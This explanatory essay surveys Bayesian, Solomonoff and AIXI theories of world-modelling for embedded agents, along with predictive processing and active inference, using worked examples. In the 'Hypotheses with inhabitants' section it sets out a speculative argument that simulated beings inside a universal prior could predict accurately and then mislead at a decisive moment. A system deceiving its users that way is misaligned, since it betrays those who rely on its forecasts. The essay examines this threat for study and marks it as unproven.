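# How mature are Bayesian and algorithmic-probability theories of world-modelling for bounded, embedded agents?

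## What a theory of world-modelling must do for an agent inside the world

A world model is whatever an agent uses to assign probabilities or expectations to future observations and to the results of its actions. Several theories describe what such a model is and how it should change with experience. In Bayesian inference, the agent gives a weight to each of a set of candidate descriptions of the world and shifts weight towards those that predicted well. Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, applies the same procedure to every description that a computer program can express. Predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and using the errors to correct itself. The mathematics is cleanest when the agent has unlimited time to think and is separate from the world it models. People, animals and robots have limited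 time and are part of the world they model, and how much of each theory applies to them is an open research question.

### A machine that predicts a coin

In a simple example, a machine watches someone toss a coin repeatedly and calls heads or tails before each toss, earning one point for each correct call. Each call is an action, and each result it sees is an observation. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next call based on everything that has happened so far. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form of this set-up, in which the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and both the next action and the next observation may depend on the entire history. The coin is an easy case because the calls have no effect on it.

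The machine does not know the coin's bias. Suppose it considers just three possibilities, that the chance of heads is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. These three make up its hypothesis class, the set of candidate descriptions that it can consider. The weights it gives them before the first toss are its prior, say 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Bayes' rule then turns old weights into new ones:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

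Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of e under h, and P(e) is the average of those probabilities over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Suppose the first toss lands heads.

| Chance of heads under the hypothesis | Prior | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |

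The products add up to P(e) = 0.5, and dividing each product by P(e) gives the last column. The machine's probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.5625, so it calls heads.

The usual measure of how well such a machine does is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark. Suppose the real chance of heads is 3/4 and the benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows that, which is to call heads every time. Each call of tails then loses half a point on average. If the machine calls heads on a tie, it calls tails only when it has seen more tails than heads, and with this coin the expected number of such calls in an endless run is exactly one. Its total expected regret is therefore at most half a point, however long the game lasts. Regret depends heavily on the benchmark. Compared with a clairvoyant who foresees each toss, the same machine loses at least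 a quarter of a point per toss on average, however long the game lasts.

A different guarantee needs no assumption about the coin. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats each hypothesis as an expert and its weight as trust. The machine's probability for any sequence of tosses is at least an expert's prior weight times the probability that expert gives the sequence. Suppose the machine and the experts are each scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The machine's score is then never lower than an expert's by more than the logarithm of one over that expert's prior weight. For the hypothesis of 3/4, with a prior of 1/4, the limit is two bits in total, even if the tosser is cheating.

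The half-point result depended on the assumption that the true chance of heads was one of the three hypotheses and had a prior probability above zero. This assumption is called realizability, or a grain of truth in game theory. When it holds, the agent's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities, by a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that Meulemans and colleagues build on. The world may change over time in any way, provided that some hypothesis describes the change.

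If the real chance of heads is 0.6, the machine is misspecified, because no hypothesis in its class is exactly true. Its weight concentrates on 1/2, the closest of the three, and its forecasts settle at 50 per cent. It still calls heads nearly always, because the little weight left on the other hypotheses favours heads, but this is luck that a slightly different game would remove. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, remark that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class.

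### The player and the game

Demski and Garrabrant's survey, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced much of the vocabulary now used to study agents inside their worlds. It begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may be unsure which one he is playing, but he knows how each would respond to any button presses. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

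Alexei is a dualistic agent, modelled as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The best-known formal example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI weights all computable environments by Solomonoff's universal prior, a mixture of computable hypotheses that gives shorter programs more weight. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over that prior, though others may do better in particular environments. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite.

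Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world that she models and acts on. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can think about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these features are entangled, and they draw four research areas from them: world-modelling, how to choose an action, how to build a trustworthy successor, and how to stop an agent's own parts from working against it. In world-modelling, Emmy faces four difficulties that Alexei does not.

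**The true world is missing from the hypotheses.** Alexei stores every candidate game in full, but Emmy cannot store even one exact copy of her world, because the copy would have to include her, and therefore itself. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this with an agent that is a finite automaton simulated by a larger computation. Their example of a suitable world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a local rule. They prove that such an agent is always limited by the size of its internal state, and that it is in the same position as an agent that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

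A fair objection is that a small description can generate a huge world. The rule of the Game of Life, for example, fits in a sentence. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but point out that an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still be able to work out only very roughly what follows. Realizability would then hold formally without helping Emmy much.

**The agent has not worked out the consequences of what it knows.** Suppose someone tells the coin machine, truthfully, that a certain long computation fixes every toss. Only the correct hypothesis is left, but the machine cannot tell what the next toss will be until it has run the computation. It cannot apply Bayes' rule either, because the rule takes P(e | h) as an input and the machine does not have that number. Ordinary probability theory rules out this situation because it requires logical omniscience, which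 is certainty about every logical consequence of whatever one is certain of.

**Time and memory are limited.** Updating three hypotheses takes three multiplications per toss. But there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary programs of 100 bits or fewer, and a computer running a billion billion steps a second would need about 80,000 years to run each of them for one step. So a bounded agent has to decide what to compute and what to forget. These limits may also change what good learning looks like. The coin machine can converge and then stop learning, but Lewandowski and colleagues construct a setting in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. Their result depends on an objective they designed, which favours behaviour that keeps getting more complex while staying predictable to the agent, so it does not show that every embedded agent must learn forever.

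**The model must include the agent itself.** Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road, whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows about roads. AIXI has a version of this problem because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypothesis class excludes any world that contains itself or another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the class excludes even the process that generates the record of AIXI's own actions and observations.

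A model that includes the agent can be smaller than one that leaves the agent out. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of how observations depend on actions, a model of how actions depend on observations, and a model of the two running together. In its example, the environment is a hidden bit that the agent reads through noise. One action resets the bit at random and the other holds it in place. An ideal predictor of the environment alone needs infinitely many states, because each further hold adds another noisy reading and shifts the odds again. But if the agent is a simple controller that never holds more than twice in a row, a finite model can predict everything the agent and environment do together. This smaller model makes no prediction about a third hold, although a world model is supposed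 to cover actions that the agent might take but does not. Demski and Garrabrant show that the same gap appears in conditional probabilities. If an agent is certain not to take an action, the probability of any result given that action comes out as zero divided by zero.

### Degrees of computability

Several objects in this field have exact definitions, but no computer can evaluate them. Some are further from being computable than others, and three levels are enough to compare them.

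*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines a number as computable if a program can produce it to any desired accuracy. For example, the probabilities in the fair-coin measure are computable because every string of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, which a program can print.

The probability that the universal prior gives to a string is approximable from below, which means that a program can print estimates of it that never fall and that converge to the right value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, sketch a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and, whenever one finishes printing the string, adds a contribution that halves with each extra bit of the program's length. The total never falls, but nobody can tell how much more it will grow, because a program that has been running for years may still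 print the string.

A number is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, though they may rise and fall on the way and there is no way to know how close the current one is. Such a program is an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. Predictions from the universal prior are limit-computable. The probability of the next symbol is one rising estimate divided by another, so late increases can push the ratio up or down. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of learning must be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary machine cannot even approach anything beyond that level. AIXI fails this standard because finding out whether two actions are exactly tied in value is too hard. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best passes, given a suitable definition of future reward.

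### Six tests of maturity

In the discussion under *Embedded World-Models*, the online version of Demski and Garrabrant's chapter, one commenter argues that an uncomputable ideal is no use to an embedded agent like Emmy. According to this commenter, such theories start with a set of practical strategies and define the ideal as searching all of them for the best, which is not a practical strategy. Any agent that someone can build is a single member of the set, so the theory covers only the extra advantage of doing what no agent can do. Another commenter replies that exhaustive search is hopeless in chess, but the same search plays decently when it is cut off after a few moves and the final position is given a rough score. The first commenter answers that many different procedures approach the same optimum, and the optimum does not explain why one of them still works when cut short and another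 does not.

The objector is right about that last point, which is a reason not to call a working program an approximation to an ideal merely because the two behave alike. But the point does not apply to a theorem about an agent with stated limits on its time and memory. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory that helps us understand the phenomenon, and do not require that anyone be able to run it. A theory can provide understanding without being runnable, and vice versa. Six questions distinguish these two properties.

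1. Does the theory define its object precisely? AIXI passes, with a definition that fits on one line.
2. Does the object exist? A definition may ask for the impossible. No computable assignment of probabilities, for instance, is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory.
3. Has anyone proved a guarantee about it? The content of the guarantee counts as well. That AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior is true almost by definition.
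4. Does the guarantee hold at finite times, with a rate? The two-bit bound on the coin machine holds after every toss. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem, taken alone, promises convergence and sets no date for it.
5. Can a machine compute it feasibly? Limit-computability is the bare minimum. A feasible method finishes within the time and memory that a real machine has, and a guarantee about how much data an agent needs is silent on how long it must think about each item.
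6. Has anyone built it and tested it? What people build is often a stand-in. Lewandowski and colleagues define their objective through the lengths of shortest programs, which no one can compute, and then train networks on prediction error instead. In those tests deep linear networks kept adapting better as they grew, while the usual nonlinear ones struggled. That is evidence about the stand-in first and the theory second.

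The coin machine passes all six tests. It would still be useless to Emmy, because its builder gave it the right hypotheses, nothing in its task is hard to compute, and the coin does not react to its calls. How much a pass on any test counts therefore depends on the difficulties the theory had to handle to get it.

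## Bayesian updating and Solomonoff's universal prior

Unlike the coin machine, an agent in an unfamiliar world has no builder to put the right hypothesis on its list. One remedy is to make the list longer. Solomonoff extended it about as far as computers allow, to include every probability distribution that a program can compute. With unlimited computing time, this method comes close to solving the problem of prediction. It works much less well for choosing actions, and no machine can carry it out exactly.

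### Merging of opinions

Blackwell and Dubins's convergence theorem compares two probability assignments, P and Q, over infinite sequences of observations. It assumes that every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q, a condition called absolute continuity. If both assignments update on the same growing record, then with P-probability one, the largest disagreement between them about any event shrinks to zero (Neth, 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). This includes events about the infinite future, such as heads making up 60 per cent of all tosses.

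Let P be the true process and Q the agent's prior. If Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P, the agent ends up forecasting as though it knew P. Realizability, which means that P is among the agent's hypotheses with some prior weight w > 0, guarantees this condition because Q then gives every event at least w times its true probability.

Without realizability the guarantee can fail, as it does for the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. The long-run share of heads will almost certainly be 0.6, but the coin machine gives that event probability zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Good forecasts of the next observation are easier to get than agreement about the whole future. For example, if a machine spreads its prior evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, its forecast for the next toss converges to 0.6. But it still gives probability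 zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.6, so its probabilities for the whole future never fully merge with the true ones.

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot objected to the words "with probability one". A theorem that Paul Lévy published in 1937 implies that a Bayesian agent is always certain that its estimate of any quantity will converge to the right value, but this certainty comes from the agent's own prior. Belot called it arrogance, because failure can be the typical outcome in a topological sense that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. A set of sequences is thin if, whatever an observer has seen so far, some further observations would rule the set out. A set is topologically small if it is a union of countably many thin sets. Topological size and probability can differ even for a fair coin. The sequences in which the proportion of heads converges to one half have probability one but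 form a topologically small set.

*Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) works out which questions are open to the objection when the agent's prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability. If finitely many observations settle the question, the agent converges to the truth on every sequence. If observations can confirm the answer, refute it or decide it in the limit, the agent converges on all but a topologically small set of sequences. At every higher level of complexity, there are questions for which an agent with a computable prior converges only on a topologically small set, although it assigns probability 1 to converging. One such question is whether the sequence is random by the standards of the agent's own prior.

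The favourable half of this result is weaker than it looks, because an agent that waits for a finite question to settle will see the answer anyway. The unfavourable half concerns questions about an infinite future, which a finite agent seldom has to answer. The result does not establish how good the agent's forecasts are before a question settles.

### A prior made of coin flips

Solomonoff's prior comes with an answer to that. Building it takes four steps.

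1. Choose a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other once it has read suitable instructions. This one reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, and it can never take back a bit that it has printed.
2. Write the program by flipping a fair coin. The chance that the flips begin with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a chance of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it.
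3. Define the universal prior of a string x as the total chance that the output begins with x. In symbols, M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print x and has no shorter beginning that already does so.
4. Predict by conditioning. The probability that the next bit is 1, given x, is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added.

Suppose the record is ten zeros and, for simplicity, only two programs print it. An 8-bit program prints zeros for ever, and a 14-bit program prints ten zeros followed by ones. The probability of another zero is 2^(−8) / (2^(−8) + 2^(−14)), which is 64/65 or about 98 per cent. The full calculation has infinitely many terms but works in the same way. It excludes programs that contradict the record and gives the shortest remaining programs the most weight.

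Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the two probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one. Neth describes how to repair this by either rescaling the probabilities or interpreting the gap as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, treats the gap mainly as an unavoidable consequence of the mathematics. Although a program can list all programs, none can list exactly those that never stop printing.

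The prior has a second form, which looks more like the coin machine. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, write it as M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x). Here ν runs over every assignment of probabilities, including those that leak, that a program can approximate from below, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each ν is a hypothesis with prior weight 2^(−K(ν)). The two forms agree up to a constant factor, and the rest of this section uses whichever is more convenient.

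### A total error of 35

Let μ be the true process, and assume that it is computable. Every term in the sum for M(x) is zero or more, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for μ:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

This property, called dominance, holds for every string x. Taking logarithms shows that M's total logarithmic score is at most K(μ) bits worse than the true process's score. The same argument gave the coin machine's two-bit limit.

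In a deterministic world, the limit caps the number of mistakes. Each time M gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit of score. M therefore makes at most 100 such mistakes over an infinite sequence generated by a 100-bit program.

A world with real chance in it needs three more steps.

1. Average the logarithm of μ(x) / M(x) over the strings that μ produces. By dominance the average is at most K ln 2, however long the strings are.
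2. Split that average into one term for each prediction, which is possible because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits. The term for a single prediction is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far M's forecast lies from the true one.
3. Apply Pinsker's inequality. For a single bit, the relative entropy is at least twice the square of the gap between the two probabilities.

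Dividing by two gives Solomonoff's bound of 1978:

expected total of (M's probability of a 1 − true probability of a 1)² ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

For a 100-bit world, the right-hand side is 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 35. The errors are differences between predicted and true probabilities, so a predictor that always gives a fair coin a one-half chance of heads has no error, even though anyone betting on the tosses would lose about half the time.

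Because the total is finite over an endless sequence, the gaps must shrink towards zero and only a limited number can be large. In a 100-bit world, the expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by 0.5 or more is at most 139. The limit is 3,466 for misses of 0.1 or more, and about 347,000 for misses of 0.01 or more. Runs with far more error are rare. Hutter and Muchnik prove this for a related distance, whose expected total in the same world is at most 69. The chance that this total reaches 79 is below 0.7 per cent.

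But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. A world that prints zeros for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and ones from then on has a short program, because 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe. By the time the first 1 arrives, M gives it a tiny probability, yet this failure adds only about 1 to the total. Errors can also be concentrated at the start. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m mistakes in the first m predictions. So an agent about to make one important forecast learns very little from the number 35, unless it has a separate reason to think it has already made most of its errors.

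The convergence can also fail, though only on sequences with total probability zero. Hutter and Muchnik construct a universal prior, a computable process and a sequence on which the forecasts fail to converge, even though the sequence passes every computable test of randomness for that process. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes a predictor that avoids this failure by forecasting with the computable process that best explains the data so far. Its total squared error is finite on every such random sequence.

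### AIXI in one formula

So far the agent has only watched. AIXI combines the same predictor with planning. Let m be the last time step that the agent cares about, and let a percept e be an observation together with a reward r. At time t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ_{p : U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(p))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the universal prior again, over programs that read the agent's actions and print its percepts on the universal machine U. The agent learns because the sum excludes programs that fail to reproduce the past. The bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work back from step m to the present. At each step, the sums average over what the world might do and the maxima select the best action.

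Leike and Hutter explain that, by Solomonoff's theorem, AIXI's estimate of the reward from following its own policy converges to the true value. The theorem does not cover actions that AIXI does not take, because AIXI gets no data about them.

### Which universal machine?

K depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translator program, so changing the machine alters K by at most the translator's length and shifts the error bound by a constant. That constant can be arbitrarily large. In Neth's example, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program in Python than "print ten zeros, then ones". On a machine with the second command built in, the second program can be shorter, and the predictor then assigns a higher probability to a one after ten zeros.

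The usual reply is that the difference disappears as data accumulate. Each universal prior dominates every other, so after rescaling they satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition and almost surely merge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice matters only for short records, and that any record can be lengthened by prefixing it with existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science. Sterkenburg replies that it matters whether the machines or the record is fixed first. Once two machines are fixed, the complexities per bit that they assign to the record converge as it grows. But for any fixed record, however long, one can choose two machines whose probabilities for it differ by any factor. An agent making a decision has one fixed record, so the second case applies to it.

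Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the prior's dependence on the choice of machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that such an average is itself the universal prior of some other machine. Young builds the average for a different purpose, to describe learning from an unordered collection of sequences. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to pick out natural machines by how easily others can simulate them. The attempt failed because it needed a stationary distribution over machines, and none exists.

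These defects are tolerable for pure prediction, because a predictor based on any universal machine eventually predicts well. AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, however poor, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from it. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the ordinary weights by ε/2. The result is still a universal prior, which they call dogmatic.

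If ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure from the policy leads to permanent zero reward, so it values a departure at less than 0.01. As long as the policy's expected value is higher than that, the agent follows it. While it does, the environment that punishes departures and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so no evidence lowers the 99 per cent. In a game that pays one point for each correctly predicted bit, this prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets every third bit right, when random guessing would get half.

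The weight of the ordinary hypotheses fell by a factor of 200, which is less than eight bits. Eight extra bits add less than 3 to the upper bound on a predictor's total squared error, but they can keep AIXI from ever trying anything else. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI can have no counterpart to the theorem that, for prediction, the choice of machine matters only up to a constant.

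These results also undermined earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI was claimed to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones. Meulemans and colleagues recount another hope, that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, but bad priors provide counterexamples.

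One repair is to exclude dogmatic machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, but the theory would then depend on a natural machine that it doesn't supply. The other is to force the agent to explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its shortfall from the best achievable reward, averaged over time, goes to zero whichever machine is used. However, it sometimes takes actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where the best available reward is low and easy to get.

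### Hypotheses with inhabitants

A dogmatic prior arises only if someone chooses a bad machine. Some AI alignment researchers raise a more speculative objection, that the hypotheses themselves could cause trouble. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent beings. The beings could reason that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior that gives weight to what their universe prints. They could then make it print correct predictions until an important decision depends on the next one, and then print whatever suits them.

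This is compatible with Solomonoff's bound, which limits total loss but doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is right. Suppose the true program for the data is 100 bits long and the inhabited one is 60. While both predict correctly, the inhabited program keeps about a trillion times more weight, so M follows it when the two disagree. The mistake adds about 40 bits to M's log loss, well within the 100 bits that dominance allows.

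It is unclear whether any of this would happen. The 60 bits must describe the universe and also pick out the right stretch of output within it, and nobody knows whether that description would be shorter than the honest one. The argument also relies on the universal prior ignoring running time. A prior that penalized slow programs would heavily penalize one that simulates a civilization. For now the argument is a reason to distrust single high-stakes predictions, but no theorem supports it.

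### Putnam's diagonal argument

The deepest difficulty dates from 1963, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Rudolf Carnap's project, a formal logic of induction, could not succeed. Sterkenburg restates the argument as a clash between requiring a universal predictor to learn every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable itself.

No predictor meets both demands. For any computable predictor, we can construct an infinite binary sequence in which each digit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit of score at every step.

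The sequence can be simple. Laplace's rule of succession predicts a 1 with probability (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). Against this rule, the construction produces the endlessly alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on.

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. As the first section described, M can be approximated from below, but its predictions are only limit-computable. Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's construction to prove that the predictions cannot be approximated from below. If a program could do so, another program could write 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passed one half, then write a 0, and repeat. The estimate must pass one half each time because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a 1 a probability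 above one half before every 0, so its predictions never converge to the correct ones.

Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument also applies if we accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate and look for the best of those. The same is true at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

Defenders reply that the universal prior can be what Solomonoff called a "gold standard" for methods that people do run. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard gives much guidance. Every computable method counts as an approximation to the universal prior of some machine, so being an approximation is little reason to favour a method. It is also unclear whether the preference for short programs contributes anything, since the convergence theorem relies only on dominance, which requires just that every hypothesis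 have some positive weight.

These problems don't affect the proof of dominance, which works for any countable list of hypotheses. A machine that mixes a modest list of computable predictors therefore keeps the same kind of guarantee as Solomonoff's prior, but its list no longer contains every computable hypothesis.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that two standard defences of the universal prior cannot both be right. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary machine by saying that all universal priors merge, and the objection that nobody can compute it by appealing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not have to merge, so the first defence does not cover them.

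By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may each give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. Neither is then absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. Neth draws on Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's result that if a probability function P is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, Q, then P gives positive probability to the two moving towards total disagreement as they learn from the same evidence.

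One could admit only approximations that rule out the same computable patterns in advance. They would then merge, but only because they share an assumption of the kind Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

Neth also considers an agent that claims to hold the true universal prior and to use approximations only to report it, as a person writes 3.14 for π. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only computable probabilities, so it is unclear what holding the true prior would mean. This seems right for an embedded agent, whose beliefs are whatever its finite machinery does. No theorem guarantees that the beliefs of two such agents with different machinery will merge. They can still merge if each agent gives positive weight to what the other believes, or if both include the truth among the hypotheses they consider, but both conditions are substantive assumptions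 about the world. Separate theorems cover how good a predictor can be within fixed limits on time and memory.

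## Predictive processing and the free energy principle

The neuroscientists who developed predictive processing tried to work out how finite brains predict fairly well, whereas Solomonoff started from an ideal predictor that no machine can run. Writers on predictive processing often treat three claims as one, although each needs its own kind of evidence.

Predictive coding is a proposed algorithm for perception. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard suggested that each level of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the errors. Active inference is a rule for choosing actions, under which an agent favours actions it expects to bring preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. The free energy principle is the claim, due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that the inside of any system that keeps its structure over time can be described as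 performing Bayesian inference about its surroundings. Experiments on brains can support or undermine predictive coding, and the performance of agents can do the same for active inference, but the free energy principle depends on a mathematical derivation.

### Surprise plus a gap

All three claims use a quantity called variational free energy. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) introduces the underlying problem with the example of someone who knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. The hidden state x is ripe or unripe, and the observation y is a resonant or a dull sound. Bayes' rule gives the posterior p(x | y), the updated probability of each state, but it divides by p(y), a sum over all possible hidden states. The sum is easy with two states, but with 100 yes-or-no hidden variables it has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ terms.

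In variational inference, the agent avoids computing the sum by adjusting a simple belief q(x) to be as close as possible to the posterior.

1. Measure the gap between the belief and the posterior by their relative entropy, D = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x | y)].
2. Replace p(x | y) by p(x, y) / p(y). Because p(y) is the same for every x, it comes out of the sum: D = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x, y)] + log p(y).
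3. Call the remaining sum F, the variational free energy, and rearrange:

F = −log p(y) + D

The first term is the surprise of the observation under the model. The gap D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. The agent can calculate F using only its belief q and the model's joint probabilities p(x, y). Adjusting q doesn't change the surprise, so if the adjustment lowers F, it lowers the gap by the same amount.

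Suppose the shopper thinks that ripe and unripe are equally likely, and that ripe melons sound resonant 80 per cent of the time and unripe ones 20 per cent. The knock sounds resonant. The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for ripe and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for unripe. They add up to 0.5, which is the probability of a resonant sound, so the surprise is one bit.

| Belief that the melon is ripe | Free energy (bits) | Gap (bits) |
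|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.322 | 0.322 |
| 0.7 | 1.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.053 | 0.053 |

The first entry is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1). The minimum is at 0.8, which is the exact posterior.

In large problems, keeping q simple is what reduces the computation. A common choice is the mean-field approximation, which treats groups of hidden variables as independent of each other. If q treats each of 100 yes-or-no variables as independent, it needs 100 numbers. Bruineberg and colleagues call the approximation a drastic simplification that often works.

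A mean-field approximation can also make an agent certain of something its evidence left open. Suppose two lamps share a switch, and the evidence makes it equally likely that both are on or both are off. If a mean-field belief is uncertain about either lamp, it gives some probability to one being on and the other off. The posterior gives that outcome zero probability, so the belief's free energy is infinite. Free energy is lowest when the agent is certain that both lamps are on, or certain that both are off.

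### Perception by correcting errors

Predictive coding lowers free energy in the special case where the agent's beliefs are bell curves. For example, an agent might expect a temperature of 10 degrees and read 14 on a thermometer. The reading pulls its estimate up and the expectation pulls it down, each in proportion to its distance from the current estimate divided by its variance. If the two variances are equal, the estimate settles at 12. If the thermometer's variance is three times the expectation's, it settles at 11. The agent reaches both estimates by repeatedly making small corrections, and they match the results of Bayes' rule.

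In hierarchical predictive processing, the estimates at one level serve as the data for the next, so each unit needs to exchange signals only with its neighbours. This makes the scheme attractive as a theory of cortex, and neuroscientists have used it to explain attention and binocular rivalry, in which perception switches between two pictures when each eye sees a different one. These successes do not establish that the brain's model of the world is good. When the posterior has several peaks, the procedure may settle on a minor one and miss the rest.

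### The price of information

Variational free energy scores a belief about an observation that the agent already has. To choose an action, the agent must score observations that have not happened yet, and active inference does this with expected free energy:

G = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

The agent follows the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. Its preferences are a probability distribution that assigns higher probability to outcomes it likes. Information gain is the relative entropy between the beliefs it would hold after an outcome and its current beliefs.

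Before the shopper knocks, her uncertainty is 1 bit. Either sound would leave her 80 per cent sure of the answer and reduce her uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so she would gain 0.28 bits of information by knocking. But knocking may also annoy the shopkeeper. If her preferences give a calm shopkeeper a probability of 0.9 and an annoyed one 0.1, the penalty for annoying him is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and she should knock if the chance of annoying him is below about 9 per cent. With preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, she should accept a risk of up to 48 per cent.

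The agent therefore values information for its own sake, whereas AIXI values it only for the reward it may bring later. How much the agent values information relative to other things depends on how the designer specifies its preferences. The information bonus also gives little incentive to explore to the dogmatic agent of the previous section, which is 99 per cent sure that leaving its policy means zero reward forever. That agent expects to gain only about 0.08 bits from finding out whether this is true.

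The derivation of F does not justify this rule. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022), which defends the free energy programme, states that expected free energy is not a bound on surprise. An agent that minimizes it makes a further assumption, which needs support from other arguments or from results.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

*AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, describes an active-inference agent that learns simple video games from pixels. Its model has four parts. The first groups the pixels of each frame into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling and sliding. The fourth predicts which motion and what reward will come next, based on an object's own state, the nearest other object and the agent's action. If no existing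 component fits a new observation well enough, the agent adds one. Every 500 frames, it tries merging components that seem redundant.

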